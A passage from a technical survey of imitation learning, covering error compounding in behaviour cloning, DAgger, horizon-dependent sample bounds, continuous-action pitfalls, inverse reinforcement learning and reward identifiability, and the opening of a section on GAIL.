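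Ross and colleagues cite an intermediate case from Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output. Their formula for the expected number of wrong outputs corresponds to a sequence in which one error makes the following outputs wrong until a second error makes them right again. With the same 1% error rate and 100 steps, the formula gives about 29 wrong outputs.

Long episodes remain a problem even at lower error rates. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, the loss from irreversible mistakes is 0.055 over 10 steps and 4.9 over 100, so an episode 10 times as long has 89 times the loss.

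### Corrections where the learner goes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses the problem in five steps:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy, and store every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
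5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, which stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with useless states. The expert never has to supply a probability.

DAgger's guarantee depends on *recoverability*, which Ross and colleagues measure by the cost of a single wrong action when the expert takes over straight afterwards. In terms of rewards, the largest such cost is

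$$u = \max_{s,a}\big[Q^{E}(s,\pi_E(s)) - Q^{E}(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q^E(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert. To see how $u$ enters, begin with an episode played entirely by the expert, and hand it over to the learner one step at a time. Each handover matters only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then it costs at most $u$. If the learner disagrees in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states it visits itself, its total loss is at most $uH\varepsilon$. With 1% errors, 100 steps and mistakes that each cost five steps of reward, the bound is 5.

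Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy with a guarantee of this form, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. The proof requires a strongly convex training loss, such as that of a regularised linear model. The guarantee is useful only if some policy in the learner's class fits the pooled data well, because $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best such policy.

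When one mistake can ruin the whole episode, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the guarantee is no better than cloning's. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) calls single-step recoverability "often a very strong requirement". The racing game Super Tux Kart met this requirement easily because a kart that fell off reappeared in the middle of the track.

In that game, Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer from a shrunken image of the screen. More laps of human driving did not improve cloning, because the laps were nearly alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger used one lap of data per round, about 1,000 images. Its policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

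They also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The policy trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and so its recorded actions included no examples of getting free. DAgger's policy travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of about 4,250. The average rose to 3,030 when the planner chose half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on.

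DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where the program read a word one letter at a time and used its previous answer as a clue. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% when the program trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong answer changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same.

### Counting whole trajectories

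The $H^2$ bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues examined how well a cloned policy performs after training on $n$ demonstrations. Let $R$ be the largest total reward possible in an episode, and let $|\Pi|$ be the number of policies the learner can choose from. The usual calculation puts the error per step at about $\log|\Pi|/n$ and multiplies it by $RH$ to account for compounding errors. Each factor can be tight on its own, but both cannot be tight at once when the learner can represent a deterministic expert exactly.

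The simplest case to check is one in which every candidate policy is deterministic, the expert is among them, and cloning picks a candidate that matches every recorded action. Consider a bad candidate that would disagree with the expert somewhere in a fraction $x$ of the expert's trajectories. The chance that $n$ recorded trajectories all fail to expose it is $(1-x)^n \le e^{-nx}$. The chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-nx}$, which falls to a chosen level $\delta$ when

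$$x = \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, $x$ is 0.018. With 99% confidence, the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in at most 1.8% of episodes, whether they last 10 steps or 10,000. This bound also holds when the learner chooses the actions, because its trajectory matches the expert's until they first disagree. Even if the learner earns no reward in any episode with a disagreement, it loses at most $0.018R$ on average.

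The learner with a 1% error rate per step would disagree with the expert at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes. The compounding argument is correct for that learner, but with enough data cloning would not select it, because it would be very unlikely to match 1,000 complete demonstrations.

For policies that assign probabilities to actions, Foster and colleagues proved a similar result using the log loss. If the expert is deterministic and realizable, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

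$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The log loss is also less sensitive to imperfect training. If the optimiser misses the minimum by a small amount per trajectory, the bound rises by about $R$ times that amount. With a loss that only counts wrong actions, the bound can rise by $RH$ times that amount.

The horizon $H$ no longer appears in the formula, but $R$ and $|\Pi|$ can still depend on it. $R$ stays fixed if the only reward is a point for finishing the task, but it grows with $H$ if every step can earn a point. The size of the policy class, $|\Pi|$, depends on *parameter sharing*. A network that uses the same weights at every step has a fixed number of parameters, while a learner with separate parameters for each step has $H$ times as many. The table shows how, for a deterministic expert, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap in return grows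 with the horizon.

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total reward | No growth | $H$ |
| Up to 1 point per step | $H$ | $H^2$ |

The $H^2$ entry agrees with older results for learners that store a separate table of actions for every step. Such a learner can reach a state at step 40 that appears in the recordings only at step 12, so it has no action to copy (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*). DAgger can improve on $H^2$ when mistakes are recoverable, but when they are irreversible, no method that queries the expert can do so in the worst case.

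Knowing the transition rule reduces $H^2$ to $H^{3/2}$ for these learners, which is ten times smaller at 100 steps, because the learner can plan a way back to familiar states. Rajaraman and colleagues describe GAIL and AIRL as approximate versions of methods that use this knowledge. But almost all practical imitation learners share parameters across steps, so they do not face the $H^2$ problem.

### Experts that act at random

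A random expert is harder to clone, even for a learner that shares parameters. Leaving out constants and the confidence level, the bound that Foster and colleagues derive is

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + R\log n\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[(V^{E}(s_h) - Q^{E}(s_h,a_h))^2\big].$$

$V^E(s)$ is the expert's expected return from state $s$, so $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. In the corridor, left and right are equally good, so the choice between them adds almost nothing to $\sigma^2$, and nearly all of it comes from the rare decision to stay in the middle.

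Because of the square root, halving the first term takes four times as many demonstrations, while halving the bound for a deterministic expert takes only twice as many. If every step can earn a point, $\sigma$ can be as large as $H$, and the number of demonstrations grows as $H^2$ even with shared parameters. Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this in general, even one that queries the expert. The growth is linear again if no single action changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount.

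### Tests from 50 to 500 steps

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same architecture as the expert network, so it could represent the expert exactly, but started it from random weights. In two of the tasks, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average return at about 1. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure controls its joints to walk to the right. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between learner and expert hardly changed with the horizon.

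The other task was Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, where the gap shrank slightly in longer episodes. The researchers suspect that longer recordings helped because they contain more state-action pairs. In both tasks, the researchers made the experts deterministic by having each network always take the mean or most probable action of its distribution.

Longer episodes did make cloning worse in a task where a small transformer had to close open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the policy being harder to learn rather than to compounding errors. The expert network's weights grew with sequence length, a rough sign that the learner needed a richer class of policies. The same pattern was milder in a driving task with obstacles.

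The experiments are better evidence for cloning over long horizons than for the log loss in particular. Squared error did about as well as the log loss in Walker2d and the driving task, although the researchers could not get the policy to train properly with it in Beamrider.

### What remains of the case for inverse reinforcement learning

Foster and colleagues show that, for deterministic experts, the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows at most linearly with the horizon $H$, and does not grow at all if the total reward is fixed. This holds if the learner can represent the expert, shares parameters across steps and trains on enough data for the size of its policy class. Under those conditions, the result refutes the premise of a common argument for IRL and GAIL. That argument takes the $H^2$ bound to mean that cloning inevitably needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the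 square of the horizon, so long tasks seem to call for a method that reasons about whole trajectories.

They also proved that no method can do better in every such problem. Their counterexample has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and mistakes are easy to correct. Every algorithm, including IRL with a perfect simulator, still has a loss of order $H/n$, even if it knows the transition rule and can query the expert.

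Cloning is still not the best choice for every problem. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a complicated random rule, but the second move can easily correct any first move. Cloning must learn that rule, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a few episodes. Foster and colleagues also expect IRL methods that know the transition rule or can sample from the environment to need fewer demonstrations than cloning in some problems.

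DAgger's success in the racing game is also consistent with the theorem. The main result does not cover learners too small to represent their expert, and the racing controller was linear, so it probably could not represent the human's steering. It was also trained with squared error.

### Continuous actions

The trajectory-counting argument depends on the learner being able to match the expert's action exactly. That is reasonable for discrete actions, such as pressing a button or choosing a token, but not for continuous ones such as a steering angle, where an output of 0.3001 counts as a disagreement if the expert chose 0.3.

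*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of such a function, but in the worst case it still gets the exact value wrong almost everywhere. By the trajectory count, it then departs from the expert in every episode, which makes the bound useless. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can compound.

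The paper goes on to prove that these small errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that seem forgiving. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The system is *stable*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system runs without control and when the expert controls it. The learner does not know the system's dynamics and sees only demonstrations. It must produce a *simple* policy, one that varies smoothly with the current state, ignores the past and adds at most random noise of a fixed kind. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states, there are problems in which the error in use is at least of the order of

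$$\min\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\ c\},$$

where $c$ depends on how sharply the policy can bend. The factor $1.05^H$ is 131 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

The proof centres on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two coordinates, and the expert always keeps the first at zero. With one setting of the paper's parameters, a deviation in the first coordinate is multiplied at each step by 1.5 in system A and by −0.875 in system B, before any control is applied. System A is still stable without control, because the second coordinate pulls the first back towards zero. But in both systems, the learner learns from the demonstrations to cancel the second coordinate's influence on the first.

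The learner then has to control the first coordinate itself. The expert would remove a deviation of size $x$ in one step by responding with $-1.5x$ in system A and $+0.875x$ in system B. The recordings contain no deviations, so the learner cannot tell which response is right. If it responds with $ax$, each step multiplies the deviation by $1.5 + a$ in system A and $-0.875 + a$ in system B. The best compromise is $a = -0.3125$, which makes these multipliers 1.1875 and −1.1875. In either system, a deviation of 0.001 then grows in size to 0.17 in 30 steps.

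Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would fail to copy the expert in the states that the recordings cover. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations of a system built on this idea, random control signals ended up closer to the expert's path than any of the learned policies. During training, the cloned policy's error when controlling the system rose while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so the usual validation test would not have revealed the problem.

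The theorem describes a worst case, and cloning can work well with continuous actions. Walker2d has them, and the gap there stayed flat up to 500 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify several ways around the result:

- **Richer policies.** A policy can commit to several actions at a time, a practice called action chunking, or use randomness that depends on the state, as diffusion policies do. Both reduced the error in the simulations, and chunking avoided exponential growth. Policies that remember past states or change abruptly can also escape the particular construction in the proof.
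- **More varied demonstrations.** If the expert's states spread out smoothly in every direction, for example because someone adds noise to its actions, plain cloning has an error that grows only in proportion to the horizon. This holds even if the system is unstable without control, provided that the expert stabilises it.
- **Knowledge of the dynamics.** A learner that knows how the system responds can consider only policies that keep it stable, although the search may be expensive.

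Richer policies don't fully solve the problem. The paper proves that when a system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, error can grow exponentially for every method that learns only from demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it produces.

The theorem also applies to IRL that uses only recordings, because it limits the policy a method can output, however the method finds it. Knowing the expert's action probabilities in the recorded states would not help either, because a deterministic expert's recorded actions already determine them. In the two-coordinate example, one correction from the expert after a small deviation would show the learner which response to copy. The learner could also work this out without further help from the expert, from one run that showed how the system reacts.

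## Inferring a reward from demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the search for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Most IRL methods use the transition rule or runs of the learner to find it.

### The problem and its trivial answers

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of finding the reward in a Markov decision process from its states, actions and transition rule, and the behaviour of an expert who acts optimally in it. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill and for discovering what reward a natural system is optimising.

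They began by describing every reward that fits a known policy. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and label the expert's action in each state $a_1$. Let $V(s)$ be the expert's expected discounted return from state $s$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the proof that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and every other action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1)\,V(s') \ \ge\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

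The average value of the next state must be at least as high after the expert's action as after any other action. For a fixed policy, $V$ is a linear function of the reward, so this condition is a set of linear inequalities that standard software can solve.

A reward of 0 in every state is consistent with any demonstrations, because every policy then earns 0 and is therefore optimal, including the expert's. If the reward can depend on the action, paying 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else also makes the expert's policy optimal, but this only restates the policy as a reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this second reward as an example of how little optimal behaviour reveals.

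Ng and Russell chose, from all the rewards that fit the expert's behavior, one under which the expert's policy scores higher than the alternatives by as much as possible. This heuristic rules out the zero reward, but the expert's real reward may be different.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do as well as the expert without finding the right reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For a car, the features might record whether it has just hit something and which lane it is in. The expected return of a policy is then

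$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

If two policies have the same feature totals $\mu$, they earn the same return whatever the weights are. If their totals are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for any weight vector of length 1 or less. The algorithm uses this fact:

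1. Average the feature totals of the demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

The output is a list of policies. A person can pick a good one, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each episode, using probabilities that make the average totals match the expert's.

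With $k$ features and a confidence level of $1-\delta$, a sufficient number of demonstrations is

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of states, which matters when there are millions. But it is very conservative. For 15 features, a discount of 0.9, 95% confidence and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, it requires about 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng also used 15 features in a driving simulator, but got recognisable imitations of several driving styles from one two-minute recording of each.

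They also compared the method with three ways of copying the expert directly, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward. IRL came close to the expert's return with far fewer demonstrations than any of the copying methods. Two of those methods used the same action probabilities throughout a block, so they could not represent the expert. The third repeated the expert's action in cells that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random everywhere else. None was a network that could generalise from one cell to the next. The IRL learner was also given the transition rule and the exact features from which the reward was built. The result is therefore good evidence that this information helps, but only weak evidence against cloning.

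### Maximum entropy

When an expert makes mistakes, there may be no reward, apart from trivial ones, that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, and many different mixtures of policies match the expert's feature totals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the most random distribution over trajectories that still matches those totals, so that it favours some trajectories over others only as far as the match requires.

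When actions have certain outcomes, the result has a simple form. If $f_\zeta$ is the feature total of trajectory $\zeta$, then

$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{w\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

Trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.72 times as likely. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare.

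The learner chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The log-likelihood of one demonstration is $w \cdot f_\zeta - \log Z(w)$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the model's own average of the features, so the gradient over all the demonstrations is

$$\nabla L(w) = \underbrace{\tilde f_E}_{\text{expert's average}} - \underbrace{\sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid w)\,f_\zeta}_{\text{model's average}}.$$

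Training stops when the two averages agree, which gives the learner the same guarantee on return as Abbeel and Ng's method.

Suppose a driver chooses between route A, a motorway, and route B, a back road, and takes A on 80% of trips. The routes differ in one feature, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. At a weight of 0, the model gives each route a probability of 50%, so the gradient is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. A step of size 1 raises the weight to 0.3, and the model now gives A a probability of $e^{0.3}/(e^{0.3}+1)$, or 57%. The next gradient is 0.23, which raises the weight to 0.53 and the probability to 63%. The fit ends when the probability reaches 80%, at a weight of $\ln 4 = 1.39$.

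A cloned policy would get to 80% by counting trips. IRL only differs when the same weights have to account for many decisions at once, as in a road network. Listing every route is then impossible, and the model's average takes more work:

1. Start from the destination and work backwards, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes that lead on from each road segment.
2. Turn these sums into a probability for each turning.
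3. Work forwards from the origin to find how often the model uses each segment.
4. Compute the model's average features, subtract them from the expert's and adjust the weights.

Steps 1 and 2 solve a softened reinforcement learning problem for the current reward, and the learner must solve it again after every adjustment to the reward. This inner loop takes more computation than any other part of classical IRL. GAIL and adversarial IRL do not run it to completion each time.

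Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as speed limit, road type and the sharpness of turns. The table shows how well each method predicted the routes of 7,403 trips outside the training set, given their origins and destinations.

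| Method | Distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for a reward that makes the observed routes better than all others by a clear margin. In the action-based model, the probability of each turn depends on the best route after it. If three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, this model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The gain from maximum entropy was statistically significant but small, and the test did not include a cloned policy.

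### Expert decisions with uncertain outcomes

The formula for $P(\zeta \mid w)$ assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues extended it to random outcomes by multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can go wrong.

Suppose a driver can choose between a safe road worth 0 and a shortcut worth 3 half the time and −100 the other half. The safe trajectory has weight $e^0 = 1$, the successful shortcut has weight $0.5e^3 = 10.0$, and the failed shortcut has almost none. The model therefore predicts that the expert will take the shortcut and get through safely 91% of the time. No driver could achieve that, because the shortcut fails half the time. Its expected return is −48.5, so a sensible expert would avoid it.

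Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the error by counting only the randomness in the expert's choices, given what the expert knows at each step. The expert in this model maximises the reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and its policy satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \quad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \quad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

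$Q$ averages over outcomes before the exponential is taken, so the shortcut scores −48.5 and its probability is practically zero. The gradient is still the expert's average features minus the model's. Gleave and Toyer show that the same method works for a reward computed by a neural network, with the reward's gradient replacing the features, although the maximum-entropy justification then no longer applies.

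### What demonstrations leave open

Even unlimited demonstrations reveal only the expert's policy, and many rewards lead to the same policy. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which ones. Suppose the expert is *entropy-regularised*, meaning that it maximises its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, as in the equations above with $\lambda = 1$. Then a reward fits the policy if and only if it has the form

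$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a],$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. In the corridor of five cells and three actions, a reward consists of 15 numbers. The policy supplies only 10 independent ones, because the probabilities in each cell add up to 1. The other 5 are the values of $v$.

Adding the terms in $v$ to a reward is called *potential-based shaping*. Along a trajectory, their discounted sum is $v(s_1) - \gamma v(s_2) + \gamma v(s_2) - \gamma^2 v(s_3) + \dots$, and all terms cancel except $v(s_1)$. Every policy gains the same amount from the same starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

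Suppose the driver in the two-route example turns left to reach the motorway and right to reach the back road. A *road reward* of 1.39 for being on the motorway could explain the driver's choices. So could a *turn reward* of $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ for turning left and $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$ for turning right. Both give a motorway trip 1.39 more than a back-road trip, so both predict that the driver will take the motorway 80% of the time. But if engineers rebuild the junction so that left leads to the back road and right to the motorway, the road reward predicts that the driver will turn right 80% of the time, while the turn reward still predicts 80% left turns.

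Recordings from the rebuilt junction would settle the question. Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this: if the expert has the same reward in two environments whose transition rules or discount factors differ enough, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Episodes with a fixed horizon can also help. Near the end of an episode, the expert has little future reward to consider, so its choice of action mostly reflects the immediate reward. One such environment is enough if the reward does not change over time, the final reward is known, and the expert's actions have sufficiently varied effects.

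The scale of the reward is also unknown, because the policy depends only on $r/\lambda$. An 80% share for the motorway fits a weight of 1.39 with $\lambda = 1$, or 13.9 with $\lambda = 10$. The scale does not affect which policy is best under the reward, but it matters if an engineer wants to add another term, such as a fuel cost, and must decide how heavily to weight it.

All of these results assume that the expert chooses in the way the model describes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people do not. For example, most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but studies of human behaviour contradict both assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the expert led to large errors in the inferred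 reward and a more accurate model reduced them. Learning the model of the expert along with the reward does not fully solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann, whom they also cite, proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations can then always arrive at degenerate ones. The basic difficulty is that an expert who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative.

Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes for IRL. If the aim is to understand what a person wants, the inferred reward has to be right. If the aim is imitation, a wrong reward is acceptable as long as it helps the learner behave like the expert.

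Another approach keeps all the rewards that fit instead of choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect experts. An engineer sets an upper limit on how far each expert's return could fall below the best possible return, and the method keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits. Additional experts can only shrink the set, and a varied group can identify the rewards that make the best policy optimal even when none of the experts is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which maximum-entropy IRL keeps a fixed error while their own error bound becomes arbitrarily small.

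These guarantees can fail if an engineer sets a limit too low, because the method may then discard the true reward. A constant reward, under which every policy is equally good, always passes the test, so the method needs a further rule to choose a useful reward from the set, as Ng and Russell's method did.

### A teacher's probabilities are already a reward

Setting $v = 0$ in Cao and colleagues' formula gives $r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi_E(a \mid s)$. If the learner can read the teacher's action probabilities, this reward is available without any inference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that, as long as the transition rule and the discount factor stay the same, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under $\log\pi_E$ as under the expert's true reward, apart from the unknown scale. Anyone who only wants to rank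 policies in the original environment can therefore skip the search for a reward.

On-policy distillation uses this reward. Thinking Machines Lab scores each token with the reward $\log\pi_E$ plus a term for the learner's own log probability, which on average is an entropy bonus. If the learner also counts the scores of later tokens, as the exact gradient requires, distillation with reverse KL is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with the teacher's log probability as the reward. Coherent soft imitation applies the same idea to a cloned policy, using its log probabilities to supply a reward for further reinforcement learning.

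To predict behaviour in a changed environment, the learner has to choose the right $v$. The classification-and-regression method, called GenPQR, does this with an extra assumption that fixes the reward level in every state. In the simplest version, an *anchor action* $a_0$, such as doing nothing, always has a reward of 0. The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action, and take the logarithms of its probabilities. If the teacher's probabilities are readable, skip the training and read them.
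2. Use a series of regressions on recorded transitions to estimate the function $Q$ that satisfies $Q(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a_0)]$.
3. Set the reward to $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_0)$.

There is no inner loop, and the learner does not have to act. The recordings only need to include the state that followed each action. Training a policy on the reward would still require the environment or a method for learning from stored data.

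In a simulated task, GenPQR recovered the reward more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies more heavily on recordings of the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor action, GenPQR reduced the mean squared error of the reward from DeepPQR's 2.60 to 0.91. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor action, it reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.60. Even then, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards was only 0.73. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

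The anchor must also be correct. In the road example, an engineer might assume that driving along either road earns nothing. GenPQR would then attribute the whole 1.39 to the left turn. If the driver likes motorways, it would predict the wrong behaviour at the rebuilt junction. Knowing the action probabilities exactly would not prevent this mistake.

When the expert is nearly deterministic, a classifier's errors on rare actions can dominate the result, because the logarithm of a very small probability is large in magnitude and hard to estimate. If the expert never takes an action, the logarithm is minus infinity. A teacher with readable probabilities removes the estimation error, but it must still give every action a nonzero probability.

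Some teachers provide even more information. The Q-values of Rusu and colleagues' Atari teachers, for example, give the value of each state as well as the order of the actions, so $v$ is no longer free. If the Q-values were exact and the learner knew the transition rule, it could compute the reward directly as $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')]$.

### Planning in a changed environment

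Abbeel and Ng describe the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". When the environment changes, the responses a policy lists can become wrong, but a learner that has the reward can work out new ones.

The rebuilt junction shows that this works only if the learner has found the right reward among those that fit the demonstrations. A learner that uses $\log\pi_E$ as its reward does no better than a copied policy, because both keep turning left. To find a reward that transfers, the learner needs extra information, such as a second environment, a correct anchor or a restriction on what the reward can depend on.

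The taxi study had information of this kind. Its features described roads and turns, and the researchers assumed that drivers weigh these features the same way whatever their destination. Each destination therefore acted as a slightly different environment with the same reward, and one set of 22 weights could predict trips to any of them. A cloned policy could also take the destination as an input, but it would have to learn from the recordings how the correct turn at each junction depends on the destination, whereas the planner could use its map. The test did not change the road network, so it does not show how well the weights would predict the effect of a new bridge.

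### Inspecting the reward

A short list of reward weights is also easier to read than a policy network. Abbeel and Ng recorded five driving styles and reported the weights behind each imitation. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a careful driver and +0.234 for one who tried to hit as many cars as possible. Checking these weights before letting the car onto a road would reveal that the second imitation was rewarded for collisions.

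Other weights in the same results are harder to interpret. The driver who aimed for other cars never left the road on either side, yet the weight was −0.110 for driving off the left side and −0.006 for driving off the right. Nothing in the recording suggests that the driver disliked one nearly twenty times as much as the other. Abbeel and Ng say their theory makes no guarantee about individual weights, even though most of theirs make intuitive sense.

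Shaping makes inspection even less reliable, because it can move a reward from a road to the turn that leads there without changing the behaviour. An inspector can trust a difference between two weights only if it appears in every reward that fits the data and meets any justified extra assumptions. Kim and colleagues' sets of rewards could in principle be used to check this.

### Improving on a flawed expert

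A cloned policy reproduces the expert's mistakes along with its skill. With a reward, the learner can look for the best policy instead of copying the expert's.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated helicopter that was supposed to hover. They took a controller that was optimal for a known cost, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. They then inferred a cost from the flights and computed the best controller for it. This controller did better on the original cost than the noisy demonstrations, whereas one learned by maximum margin planning did poorly. They can guarantee that their controller does at least as well as the demonstrations, but only because the true cost was quadratic and the learner was given that form. The learner was also given a model of how the helicopter would respond.

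A learner can improve on an entropy-regularised expert in an unchanged environment without knowing the exact reward. Because $\log\pi_E$ ranks policies correctly, the learner can use it as the reward and plan without the entropy bonus. This can give a different result from always taking the expert's most probable action. Suppose a driver chooses between a motorway worth 1 and a district with five side streets, each worth 0. The entropy bonus makes the district attractive because it offers more choice, and the expert enters it with probability $5/(5+e) = 0.65$. A learner that copied the most probable turning would also enter the district. But the log probabilities add up to −1.04 for the motorway and $-0.43 - 1.61 = -2.04$ for any one side street, so the motorway is better by 1, as it is under the true reward.

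This improvement depends on correctly assuming how the expert chooses. Under the action-based model from the taxi study, a driver picks a turning according to the best route beyond it, regardless of how many routes there are. If each side street is worth 1.61 to such a driver and the motorway is worth 1, the driver enters the district with probability 0.65 and picks each street equally often. The recordings would look the same as those of the entropy-regularised driver, but the best route would be a side street. Even with the driver's exact probabilities, the learner could not tell which of the two models was correct.

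## Matching state-action frequencies with a discriminator: GAIL

Classical IRL finds a reward and then trains a policy on it, even when the policy is all the engineer wants. Ho and Ermon point out that researchers often judge an inferred reward only by the policy it leads to, and that computing the reward requires running reinforcement learning repeatedly. They worked out which policy this process produces and designed GAIL to search for it directly. Their formulas use a cost $c(s,a)$, a reward with the sign reversed.

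### One occupancy, one policy

An action affects the return partly through the states it leads to later, which makes policies awkward to optimise. The occupancy $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair, already includes those later effects. The expected total cost is therefore a plain sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

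Not every table of frequencies is a possible occupancy, because a policy can be in a state only if it starts there or arrives there. If $p_0$ gives the starting probabilities and $P$ the transition rule, a valid occupancy satisfies, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s \mid s',a)\,\rho(s',a).$$

Every non-negative table that satisfies these equations belongs to exactly one policy. As before, dividing each entry by the total for its state gives that policy. If a state's entries are 0.16 for left and 0.04 for right, the policy goes left in that state with probability 0.8.

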